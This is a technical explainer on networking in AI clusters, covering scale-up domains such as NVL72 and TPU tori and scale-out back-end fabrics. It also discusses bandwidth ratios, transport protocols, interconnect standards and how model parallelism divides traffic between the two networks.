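# Scale-up and scale-out networking in AI clusters

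## The two networks in an AI cluster, and how the back-end fabric works

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators, chips designed for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that work together to train a model or serve it to users. The accelerators exchange data as they work, and most clusters carry that data on two networks. A scale-up network connects a limited group of accelerators, called the scale-up domain, which often sits in a single server or rack. It lets each accelerator send hundreds of gigabytes a second or more. A scale-out network, or back-end fabric, is slower for each accelerator but connects these groups into a cluster that may contain a hundred thousand accelerators. In Nvidia's systems, the scale-up domain grew from 8 GPUs in the Hopper generation to 72 in the Blackwell generation, and several people in the industry think its size has limited how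 large a model companies deploy. Whether they are right depends largely on how much worse the scale-out network performs for different kinds of traffic.

### Why the chips need a network

In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accelerators Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs. Its 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which perhaps 80% is usable, so holding the model takes 13 H100s. Training it takes at least 102, because the training software also stores gradients (the computed corrections to the parameters) and other running values, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. The arithmetic requires far more chips than memory does. Processing Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens of training text in 60 days, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed,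 would take about 18,500 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000. Newer open models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, need even more memory.

When a model is split across many chips, each chip produces partial results that others need. These results travel over links, which are electrical or optical cables with a transmitter and a receiver at each end. Joining every pair of 72 accelerators directly would take 2,556 links, so designers usually connect them through switches instead. A switch has many ports, and it reads the address on each packet of data and forwards the packet through the port that leads to that address.

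Much of the traffic comes from collective operations, in which a whole group of accelerators exchanges data. If eight accelerators have each computed a list of gradients from different training text, an all-reduce adds the eight lists entry by entry and leaves every accelerator with the total. In the common ring method, each accelerator passes pieces of its list to a neighbour. An accelerator in a group of n sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the list, or 1.75 times for a group of eight. In an all-to-all, every accelerator sends different data to every other. Mixture-of-experts models use all-to-alls because their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token has to travel to the few experts it uses and back. An all-reduce or all-to-all finishes only when its slowest transfer does.

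Clusters also have a front-end network, which is ordinary data-centre Ethernet. It brings in training data from storage, sends out saved copies of the model and connects the cluster to everything else in the building. The 2025 Hot Chips conference tutorial *The Hot Chip is a Rack*, organised by engineers from AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, calls the front end the north-south network and the back end the east-west network.

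### Speeds, and what they do to a transfer

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared how fast data moves at each level of a cluster. Within a chip, it moves at tens of terabytes a second at least, and perhaps hundreds. Between chips in the same rack, it moves at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at 400 or 800 gigabits a second, or roughly 100 gigabytes. The speed therefore falls by about a factor of ten at each boundary.

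Bandwidth is only part of the cost, however. Xu and colleagues use a standard approximation for the time a communication operation takes:

T ≈ rα + D/B

Here r is the number of rounds that must happen one after another, α is the fixed delay of each round, D is the data an accelerator must send and B is the bandwidth it actually gets. For a single 100-megabyte transfer, D/B is 111 microseconds at 900 gigabytes a second, the one-way speed of the scale-up network in Nvidia's GB200 racks, and 2,000 microseconds at 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of a common network card. The Hot Chips engineers put the hardware delay below one microsecond for scale-up and above two for scale-out, which is small compared with either transfer time.

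The fixed delay, α, matters a great deal for short messages. The internal representation of one token in Llama 3.1 405B occupies 32.8 kilobytes, which takes 0.04 microseconds to send at the higher speed and 0.66 at the lower. With hardware delays of one and two microseconds, the totals are about 1.0 and 2.7 microseconds, so the network with 18 times the bandwidth is only about two and a half times faster for this message. In practice α is larger than these hardware delays because it includes the time that software takes to start the operation, and a method with many rounds incurs α in each one.

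### Why published ratios disagree

Estimates of the gap between the two networks differ by more than a factor of four. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, called scale-out "about eight times slower" in a blackboard lecture for Dwarkesh Patel, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives a ratio of 18, yet its *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* gives 36 for the same products. Both posts compare a rack whose 72 GPUs share one scale-up network with eight-GPU servers that exchange data through 400-gigabit cards.

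| Source | Scale-up figure | Scale-out figure | Published ratio | Ratio, both one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | none given | none given | about 8 | – |
| Hot Chips, hardware of late 2026 | 1.8 TB/s one-way | 0.2 TB/s one-way | 9 | 9 |
| SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek R1 | 0.9 TB/s one-way | 0.05 TB/s one-way | 18 | 18 |
| SemiAnalysis, Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 TB/s two-way | 0.05 TB/s one-way | 36 | 18 |

The published ratios of scale-up to scale-out bandwidth differ mostly because they count bandwidth differently. Network cards are rated in bits per second and scale-up links in bytes per second, but the published ratios all convert correctly, so the units explain none of the disagreement. With eight bits to a byte, a 400-gigabit card sends 50 gigabytes per second. A reader who forgets to convert will think that 1.8 terabytes per second is only 4.5 times 400 gigabits per second.

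The gap doubles from 18 to 36 when a two-way figure is divided by a one-way figure. Nvidia's 1.8 terabytes a second for the GB200 adds together what a GPU can send and what it can receive (SemiAnalysis calls this "jensen math", after the company's chief executive), while the card's 400 gigabits a second counts only one direction.

The network card accounts for the rest of the difference. With an 800-gigabit card instead of a 400-gigabit one, the ratio falls from 18 to 9, which matches Pope's figure, allowing for rounding. The older H100 also has a ratio of 9, with 450 gigabytes a second one-way inside the server and 50 outside it. A ratio of eight or nine therefore fairly describes a system whose card and accelerator belong to the same generation, while 18 applies to a newer GPU with an older card. All of these figures assume that the back end delivers the card's full speed from end to end,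 which it often does not.

### A message's path through the back end

Suppose an accelerator in one rack needs to send 100 megabytes to an accelerator in another. The data leaves through a network card, which splits it into packets, addresses them and sends them to a leaf switch, the switch that serves the accelerators in that part of the hall. If the destination is on the same leaf, the packets go straight down to it. Otherwise the leaf sends them up to a spine switch. Spines connect only to other switches, and each has a link to every leaf below it, so any spine can pass the packets down to the right leaf, which delivers them to the receiving card. This route crosses three switches. Larger clusters add a third tier above the spines, and the longest route there crosses five.

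The number of ports on a switch determines how many tiers a cluster needs. If each leaf devotes half of its k ports to accelerators and half to spines, it has as much bandwidth to the spines as to the accelerators, and two tiers can connect k²/2 accelerators. Three tiers can connect k³/4. With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect 2,048 accelerators and three can connect 65,536.

The cards at both ends use remote direct memory access, or RDMA. In ordinary networking, the operating system copies arriving data into its own buffers and then into the program's memory, which keeps a processor busy and adds delay. With RDMA, the receiving program registers a region of memory in advance and gives the sender the region's address and a key. The sending card then reads from one accelerator's memory and the receiving card writes into the other's, without either operating system handling the data.

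A lost packet disrupts this arrangement, and the two main back-end technologies prevent losses in different ways. InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, uses credits. The receiving end of each link grants the sending end credit for as much data as it has room to store, and the sending end transmits only when it has credit. If the buffer is full, data waits further back. Plain Ethernet has no such rule, so a switch with a full buffer drops packets. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) therefore usually depends on priority flow control (PFC), in which a switch whose buffer is filling up sends a pause signal to the neighbour that is filling it. Another scheme, DCQCN, acts earlier. Switches mark packets that meet a growing queue, and senders slow down in response.

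According to Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026) in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, RoCE is the dominant open standard in AI clusters but is "fundamentally insufficient for large-scale training". It sends each connection's packets along a single path, and if a packet is lost, the sender retransmits it and every packet that followed. They add that PFC and DCQCN do not scale to large clusters.

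Sending each flow over a single path causes much of the congestion. Switches choose the path by hashing the connection's addresses, which is effectively random, so two heavy flows can land on the same link while the one beside it is idle. Each flow then gets half the speed, and the whole collective operation has to wait for them. Another cause is incast, where many accelerators send to one receiver at once and exceed the capacity of the last link. Adding spine switches does not help with incast. PFC prevents overflow in both cases, but pausing a link delays every transfer in its traffic class, including those bound for uncongested parts of the network.

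*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, developed by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Their protocol, MRC, extends RoCE but turns PFC off and tolerates some packet loss. The sender spreads each connection's packets over many paths, typically 128 to 256. Each packet carries its own memory address, so the receiving card can write packets into place in any order, and the sender resends only the missing ones. MRC uses congestion marks to move traffic away from busy paths, and it stops using a path that loses a packet until probes show that the path works. It bypasses a failed path within tens of microseconds. When a training job on 75,000 GPUs started up without any list of broken links, each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute. This evidence comes from the companies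 that designed the protocol, but a production run of that size is a harder test than most laboratory benchmarks.

### What oversubscription saves and costs

Full bandwidth between all accelerators is expensive because each additional tier needs its own switches and, over longer distances, optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Operators can save money through oversubscription, which means giving the upper tier less capacity than the accelerators below it could fill. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, cite an earlier Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs that had eight islands with full bandwidth inside each and 7:1 oversubscription in the layer above them.

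That top layer needs about a seventh as many links as a full one. But when every H100 sends to another island at once, the bandwidth of each falls from 50 gigabytes a second to about 7, and a 100-megabyte transfer takes 14 milliseconds instead of two. Scale-up is then 63 times as fast as scale-out, rather than 9 times. If only a few accelerators send, they lose little bandwidth. Software can reduce the slowdown by doing an all-reduce in stages. The members of an island first add up their lists, so that each holds the island's total for one share of the list. They exchange only these shares with other islands, then distribute the results locally. Staging helps all-to-all traffic much less, because the data differ for every recipient and can't be added up on the way.

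### The 100,000-GPU cluster of 2024

When Patel and Nishball were writing, xAI, Meta, and OpenAI with Microsoft were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 H100 GPUs. Such a cluster needed over $4 billion of servers and drew about 150 megawatts, more than any single data-centre building could then supply, so builders spread it across several buildings on a campus. In one InfiniBand layout, the GPUs were divided into four islands of 24,576. Three tiers of switches gave the GPUs within each island full bandwidth to one another, and a fourth tier joined the islands with one-seventh of that bandwidth (7:1 oversubscription).

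InfiniBand needed the fourth tier because its switches at the time had only 64 ports at 400 gigabits, which limits three tiers to 65,536 GPUs. Ethernet switches from Nvidia and Broadcom had 128, so three tiers were enough. Adding a fourth takes a third more transceivers. InfiniBand switches could, however, add up numbers as data passed through them, which in theory doubles the useful bandwidth of an all-reduce. Patel and Nishball still expected the largest buyers to move to Ethernet, mainly because it was cheaper.

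Cable length mattered nearly as much. Transceivers that reach 500 metres to two kilometres could cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 metres, and those for longer distances over ten times as much. Nvidia recommended a "rail-optimised" layout, which connects the eight GPUs of a server to eight different leaf switches, so that each GPU can reach GPUs farther away through a single switch. This speeds up all-to-all traffic but puts many leaf switches several racks away from the GPUs, so the links need optics. Placing the leaf switches in the same rack as the GPUs would let cheap copper cables replace 98,304 transceivers. Copper also saved power, as an InfiniBand spine switch used 747 watts with copper and up to 1,500 watts with optics. But everything outside the GPU servers, including storage, switches and optics, added only about 10% to the cluster's power draw.

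Reliability was the bigger worry. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links can expect its first failure after 26 minutes. Each H100 reached the back end only through one network card, so a single bad transceiver could put a whole server out of action.

### Designs of 2026

Newer back ends reduce both the number of tiers and the fragility. Araujo and colleagues use an 800-gigabit card and a 51.2-terabit-per-second switch. With the usual 64 ports of 800 gigabits per switch, a three-tier network connects fewer than 100,000 GPUs. Their design splits the card into eight 100-gigabit ports and connects each to a separate, parallel network, or plane. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs. At full bandwidth, the design needs two thirds as many optics and three fifths as many switches as a three-tier network. If the link from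 a card to a leaf fails, the GPU loses an eighth of its bandwidth and the job continues. Splitting a transfer over eight planes would be awkward with ordinary RoCE, which keeps each connection on one path, but MRC makes it practical.

Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) report in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta has also adopted a multi-plane back end and a liquid-cooled switch with 128 ports at 800 gigabits a second, twice the capacity of its predecessor. Microsoft's Fairwater sites use two tiers of Ethernet with 800 gigabits a second for each GPU, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). InfiniBand remains in use, and Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* mentions both InfiniBand and Ethernet in its Azure clusters. The scale of these clusters has changed more than the principles of their networks. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that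 the site has computing power equal to 769,000 H100s, 636 megawatts for computing equipment and a capital cost of $24.1 billion.

### Links between sites

At this size a cluster can outgrow its site. Converge Digest reported that Meta once emptied five neighbouring data centres to find enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100s. Its newer Prometheus cluster occupies weatherproof tents, rented space and conventional buildings along the length of a business park. Epoch AI estimates in *Meta Prometheus* that the cluster held the equivalent of 536,000 H100s. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are now working on scale-across networking, which joins data centres in different regions.

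Meta does this with a further layer of Ethernet switches above the spines. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits a second between a pair of regions, and a typical oversubscription of 4.5:1 on the way up from each local network. At that ratio, an accelerator with an 800-gigabit card would get about 22 gigabytes a second when all accelerators send at once. The older design had a worse ratio, 7:1, and its links covered much shorter distances.

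Longer links add delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light in glass fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, so a pause signal sent over 100 kilometres takes half a millisecond to arrive, and data already on its way keeps coming for another half millisecond. On one 800-gigabit link that amounts to 100 megabytes, which the switch must store or lose; over 100 metres it would be 100 kilobytes. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers for the long links, so that PFC still works, and switches with shallow buffers close to the accelerators. Microsoft has built a dedicated optical network for AI traffic between its sites, laying more than 120,000 miles of new fibre in a single year. Even on such a network, a message to a site 1,000 kilometres away takes five milliseconds to travel through the fibre, during which an accelerator in a GB200 rack could send its neighbours 4.5 gigabytes.

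## How accelerators are joined into a scale-up domain

Scale-up networks use two basic layouts. In one, every accelerator connects to a shared set of switches, as in Nvidia's racks. In the other, each accelerator connects directly to a few neighbours and forwards traffic for the rest, as in Google's TPU pods. The second layout can connect many more accelerators, but distant ones have far less bandwidth between them.

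### Nvidia's NVL72

The GB200 NVL72 is a single liquid-cooled rack with 18 compute trays of four GPUs each and nine switch trays of two switch chips each. The GPUs and switch chips are connected by NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip. Each link carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, which gives the GPU a total of 900 gigabytes a second each way. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one per GPU.

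Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch. A GPU can send a message to another at full speed by spreading it across all 18 switches. All 72 GPUs can do this at once if each sends to a different receiver. The layout cannot hold more than 72 GPUs because they occupy every port on the switches.

### Google's torus

Google's TPUs use the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). Each chip has six links, one to each of its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The last chip in each row connects back to the first, which makes the grid a torus. A message for a chip farther away passes through the chips in between, which forward it without involving the programs they are running.

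Ironwood, the current generation of Google's TPU, joins up to 9,216 chips. Copper connects the 64 chips within each 4×4×4 block, and optical fibre connects the blocks through optical circuit switches, whose movable mirrors steer light from one fibre into another. Google can reset the mirrors between jobs to assemble blocks into a torus of the size a customer needs, or to leave out a block with a broken chip. The switches do not read packets, so they cannot redirect each message as an NVLink switch does.

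A torus is cheap to extend because each chip needs six links however many chips there are. The cost shows up in the distances.

### Why 72 and 9,216 are not comparable

Xu and colleagues propose defining the effective size of a scale-up network as the number of accelerators over which it can sustain the bandwidth and delay that the work requires. Under this definition, one machine can have different effective sizes for different kinds of traffic.

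A standard way to compare layouts is to cut the domain into two equal halves and add up the bandwidth of the links that cross the cut. In an all-to-all, about half of what each accelerator sends crosses it. An Ironwood chip can send 600 gigabytes a second, or 100 on each of its six links. If the 9,216 chips form a torus of 16 by 24 by 24, a cut across one of the long sides severs 16 × 24 rows, each in two places because the rows wrap around. The 4,608 chips in each half therefore share 768 links, which carry 76.8 terabytes a second. Each chip gets about 17 gigabytes a second across the cut, so in an all-to-all it can send at most about 33 gigabytes a second in total.

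| Layout | Accelerators | Longest path | One-way bandwidth between halves | Upper limit per accelerator in an all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | 1 switch | 32.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Torus, 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 links | 3.2 TB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Torus, 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 12 links | 12.8 TB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Torus, 16 × 24 × 24 | 9,216 | 32 links | 76.8 TB/s | 33 GB/s |

In an all-to-all across the whole pod, a TPU gets less bandwidth than a 400-gigabit network card would provide on an uncongested back-end network. Across 64 chips, it gets four times as much as the card would provide, but less than a quarter of what a GPU in an NVL72 gets.

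An all-reduce, by contrast, can use the ring method, which moves data only between neighbours. A chip can keep its six links busy by running rings in all three dimensions. The bandwidth stays near 600 gigabytes a second at any domain size, although the number of rounds grows with the domain. It is therefore fair to call Ironwood a domain of 9,216 chips for this kind of traffic. The useful size is much smaller for all-to-alls, and Google's customers usually rent only slices of a pod.

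### Huawei and Amazon

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 extends the switched layout beyond a single rack. It joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in an all-to-all network that occupies 16 racks, with two tiers of switches and optical links between them. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers in the system, or 18 per accelerator, most of them for scale-up. Huawei's individual chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so it has more reason to connect many of them.

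Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer connects 64 chips in a 4×4×4 torus, while its Trainium3 UltraServer connects 144 chips through switches.

### What limits the size

The number of ports on a switch chip is the first limit on the size of a scale-up domain, as in the NVL72. A second tier of switches removes this limit. With 72-port chips, two tiers could connect 2,592 GPUs at full bandwidth, by the same k²/2 rule as a back end. But each GPU link then uses three switch ports instead of one: one facing the GPU, one on the same switch facing up, and one on the upper switch. The network therefore needs three times as much switch capacity per GPU, and some messages take a longer route.

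The next limit is the reach of copper cable. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, an unamplified copper cable works over a metre or two, so everything in the domain has to sit in one rack or very close to it. The NVL72 has 1,296 links between GPUs and switches, and each needs four pairs of wires, two for each direction, which makes 5,184 copper cables behind the trays. Packing the hardware this closely also concentrates its heat and weight. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes, which many older data centres can neither cool nor support.

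Optical links remove the distance limit but use a lot of power. To carry 900 gigabytes a second, a GPU needs nine 800-gigabit links with a transceiver at each end. At a typical 15 watts each, the transceivers draw 270 watts per GPU, more than a fifth of what the GPU draws, or 19 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure of 20 kilowatts in 2024 when explaining why the company had chosen copper.

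Several companies hope to cut this cost by moving the optical parts from the edge of the switch box to beside the chip. In *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* ("AI infrastructure hits a wall"), Zhang Yaqi reported the views of Dave Lazovsky, who runs data-centre networking at the chip company Marvell. He said that domains must grow from 144 accelerators to about 576, that this requires optics, and that Marvell's version uses about a quarter of the power of conventional optical links. Marvell sells these parts, so his claim that customers need them deserves some caution. But the physical argument about copper is sound, and Huawei has already had to accept it.

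Failures also become more troublesome as a domain grows. Suppose each accelerator, along with its share of the cables and switches, works 99.9% of the time. All 72 accelerators in a rack would then work at once 93% of the time, but all 576 in a larger domain would do so only 56% of the time. Operators can hold a few accelerators in reserve, but this wastes some of the expensive bandwidth. Google's mirrors let it replace a whole block of 64 chips, but one failed chip can then leave 63 working ones idle.

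### Waiting for the slowest GPU

More bandwidth does not help an accelerator that is waiting for its partners to finish computing. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) measured how much time this waiting wastes. They fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on groups of four or eight Nvidia GPUs (A100, H100 and H200) and recorded about 293,000 collective operations.

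The clocks of different GPUs are not synchronized closely enough to compare arrival times directly, so the researchers relied on a collective ending at nearly the same moment for every member. A GPU that spends longer in the operation must have arrived earlier, and the difference between its duration and the shortest duration is the time it waited.

GPUs doing identical amounts of work reached the communication step hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, compared with 111 microseconds to send 100 megabytes over an NVL72's links. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting could take up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix operations across GPUs. The slowest GPU changed from one operation to the next, so replacing a faulty device would not have helped.

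To find the cause, Devraj and colleagues traced the chain of events that delayed each GPU and compared the chains for the first and last GPUs to arrive. They tested the method by inserting artificial delays, which it detected. Matrix multiplications accounted for 78% of the difference, partly because each GPU adjusts its own clock, causing small changes in speed. Fixing the clock speeds reduced the waiting but did not eliminate it, and it slowed training by up to 14%.

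A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually slow member. The researchers modelled the average wait in a domain of n GPUs as

τ(n) = b[μ + σ(γ + ln(n/m))]

where b measures how much computing times vary, m is the size of the groups used to fit the model (four), μ and σ are fitted constants, and γ is about 0.577. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the domain adds the same amount. Growing from 72 to 576 GPUs would add slightly less waiting than growing from 8 to 72 did. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because a distribution with more extreme delays fitted their data better.

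They then used the formula in a simulator to study domains they could not measure. To keep communication below 12% of each training step's time, a 72-GPU domain needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth as it had in simulations without waiting. Going from 72 to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes a second saved. With total switch capacity fixed at 518 terabytes a second, the best domain size fell from 96 GPUs to 56, with more bandwidth for each GPU.

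The measurements are convincing, but they support a weaker conclusion about large domains than the simulations suggest. The study includes no timings from a 72-GPU domain. A run on 128 GPUs confirmed that variation in computing time grows roughly as predicted, but those GPUs were in 32 separate servers. Communication time was also fairly flat around the best size, so a domain somewhat larger than ideal adds little communication time. With tensor parallelism over 16 GPUs instead of four, the best size did not change at the two lower switch capacities tested. The simulated job was training a dense model, whereas much of the demand for large domains comes from serving mixture-of-experts models. These use all-to-alls far more heavily, though their uneven workloads also make the waiting worse. In the one such model tested, the median GPU spent over 60% of its expert-related communication time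 waiting.

### Nvidia's next systems and how it counts them

The numbers in Nvidia's system names are not a reliable guide to size, because the company has changed what it counts. A Blackwell GPU is a package containing two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The "72" in GB200 NVL72 counts packages. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that future names would count dies, so it named the next rack, which has 72 packages of two dies each, Vera Rubin NVL144. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack Vera Rubin NVL72.

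The domain thus did not grow between the two generations, although the one-way bandwidth doubled to 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU. Nvidia scheduled the first Vera Rubin racks for the second half of 2026. Its larger domains are still plans in December 2026:

| Name | What the number counts | Packages in one domain | Nvidia's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | packages | 72 | in use |
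| Vera Rubin NVL72, formerly NVL144 | packages, formerly dies | 72 | second half of 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, as announced in 2025 | dies, four per package | 144 | superseded |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | packages | 144 | 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, as announced in 2026 | packages, in eight racks | 576 | 2027 |
| Feynman NVL1152 | packages, in eight racks | 1,152 | 2028 |

The name NVL576 has therefore referred to two domains that differ in size by a factor of four. The number 1,152 is ambiguous too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD contains 1,152 GPUs, divided among 16 NVL72 domains connected by a scale-out network. A forecast that a single domain of 576 or 1,152 GPUs will be available in 2026 would be wrong by a factor of eight or more.

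### The contest over standards

Nvidia's main argument for NVLink is that it works. It designs the GPU, switch and software together, has already deployed them at rack scale, and builds switches that can add up numbers in transit during an all-reduce. Since 2025 it has also licensed the technology to other chipmakers as NVLink Fusion, which Amazon plans to support in Trainium4. Customers and rivals object that Nvidia controls the technology and can charge high prices for it.

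UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) is the best-known attempt at an open equivalent of NVLink. The consortium behind it published version 1.0 in April 2025 and includes AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud division, according to Introl's article on Marvell's purchase of a switch company, *Marvell以5.4亿美元收购XConn*. Like NVLink, UALink lets an accelerator read and write another's memory directly with short messages. It allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain with a single tier of switches.

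Planned switches fall well short of that maximum. In a single tier, every switch needs at least one lane for each accelerator. UALink lanes run at 200 gigabits a second, so connecting 1,024 accelerators requires switches with a capacity of 205 terabits a second. Converge Digest reported that Marvell was planning a UALink switch of 115 terabits a second for the second half of 2026. It could serve about 576 accelerators with one lane each, or 144 with the four lanes that make up a full UALink port. With only one lane per switch, an accelerator would also have to connect to 72 switches instead of 18 to reach a one-way bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second.

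Two related projects adapt Ethernet for scale-up networks. Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), from the chip company Broadcom, describes how an accelerator can pack memory operations into Ethernet frames. Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), a project of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, aims to set common rules for the switches and links that carry those frames. Using Ethernet would let buyers choose among several established suppliers and use similar equipment for both of a cluster's networks. However, Ethernet is inefficient for short messages. A standard frame adds 38 bytes of addresses, error checks and spacing, so a 64-byte write to memory uses only 63% of the link for data, before any further headers, compared with 99% for a 4,096-byte message. Both projects try to reduce this loss by shortening headers or packing several operations together.

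AMD has ended up combining UALink with Ethernet. Its Helios rack competes with Vera Rubin and also connects 72 GPUs. Shilov (2026) reported in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that the first systems send UALink messages through Ethernet, and warned that this could hurt performance. In October AMD also joined Arista, a maker of network switches, in a programme to build Ethernet-based racks. In *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, Cooney (2026) lists Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft among the other partners and says that Arista's scale-up design follows ESUN. Meta and Microsoft therefore support both UALink and ESUN, its main open competitor.

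In December 2026 Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches, which were designed for the protocol from the start. Its chief executive told investors that "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins". Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reported that the company would work instead on UALink over Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet products.

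This was a sharp reversal, because Marvell had bought the switch company XConn partly to strengthen its UALink team, according to Lightwave's *Marvell bolsters UALink switching portfolio with XConn Technologies deal*. Lazovsky had also called UALink inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets. Weak demand for networking equipment does not explain the change, since Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) attributed Marvell's strong forecast to demand for custom chips and optical networking gear.

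Marvell published no measurement in which Ethernet performed better, so its decision is evidence more about the market than about the technology. The decision does not end UALink, because other companies, including Astera Labs, have announced native switches, and AMD's use of the protocol over Ethernet does not depend on Marvell's product. But it makes the open alternatives to NVLink more dependent on Ethernet switches, whose port counts will largely determine how big their single-tier domains can be. A current Ethernet switch with 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second can split them into 512 ports of 200, enough in principle for a domain about seven times the size of an NVL72, if builders can connect that many accelerators over distances too long for copper.

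## How a model's work is divided between the two networks

How much an accelerator gains from a fast network depends on the data it has to send, which depends on how engineers split the model. They usually combine several of four common methods. They choose the network for each method based on how much data it moves, how often, and whether computation has to wait for that data.

### Four kinds of parallelism

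A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token (the token's representation), multiplies it by large matrices of parameters and passes the result to the next layer.

In tensor parallelism, each accelerator works on part of a matrix, and an all-reduce adds up the partial results, typically twice per layer. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer on different accelerators, so each such layer needs two all-to-alls, one to the experts and one back. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator or group of accelerators a stage of consecutive layers, which passes its results to the next stage. Data parallelism gives each group its own copy of the model and different text to process. The groups then combine their gradients in training, but exchange nothing in serving, where they answer different users.

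| Method | What an accelerator sends | How often | Does computation wait? | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | partial results for every token | about twice per layer | yes | scale-up |
| Expert | token representations, to several experts each | twice per mixture-of-experts layer | yes, unless other work is ready | scale-up |
| Pipeline | token representations, once | at each stage boundary | the next stage does, unless it has another batch | scale-out |
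| Data (training) | gradients for its share of the parameters | once per training step | only for what remains at the end of the step | scale-out |

Llama 3.1 405B shows why engineers divide the traffic this way. Xu and colleagues report that Meta trained it with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs and a pipeline of 16 stages. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the representations fill 268 megabytes, and each GPU sends 470 megabytes in an all-reduce over eight GPUs. A stage has about eight layers, so each GPU sends roughly 7.5 gigabytes for tensor parallelism in one forward pass. This would take 17 milliseconds over an H100's scale-up links, which carry 450 gigabytes a second, and 150 milliseconds over its network card, which carries 50. The stage then sends 268 megabytes to the next one, which takes 5.4 milliseconds over a single card.

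Gradients are a larger load, but they are exchanged only once per training step. With the model spread over 128 GPUs, each GPU holds about 3.2 billion parameters. To combine their gradients at two bytes each, a GPU must send nearly 13 gigabytes, which takes about a quarter of a second at 50 gigabytes a second. But a training step of 16 million tokens lasts about five seconds on the 60-day schedule, and much of the exchange can take place while the GPUs are still computing other gradients.

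### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, dense model, every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few. If S is the set of chosen experts, the layer's output for a token x is

y = Σ pₑ fₑ(x), summed over the experts e in S

where fₑ(x) is the output of expert e and pₑ is the weight that the router gives it. DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight of 256 experts per layer and adds one shared expert that every token uses. It stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Kimi K3 is sparser still, with 16 of 896 experts chosen.

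Mixture-of-experts models save computation but need more communication, and the pattern of that communication changes constantly with the router's choices. The trend towards many small experts has also made tensor parallelism less useful. In a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Reiner Pope argued that today's experts are too small to be worth splitting further.

### Prefill and decode

Serving a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the tokens of the user's prompt together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. To avoid reprocessing earlier text, the model keeps intermediate results for every previous token in a KV cache and rereads them at each pass.

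Prefill sends large messages, so bandwidth matters most. Decode sends small ones in rapid succession. Xu and colleagues calculated the time available for each all-reduce in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and therefore needs about 252 all-reduces per token. If a token is to take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each all-reduce has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds.

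Decode also has to read the model's weights from memory on every pass. Operators process many users' tokens in one batch so that each read serves all of them, but larger batches make each user wait longer per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a wider expert group helps because each accelerator stores fewer experts and receives tokens for them from more users.

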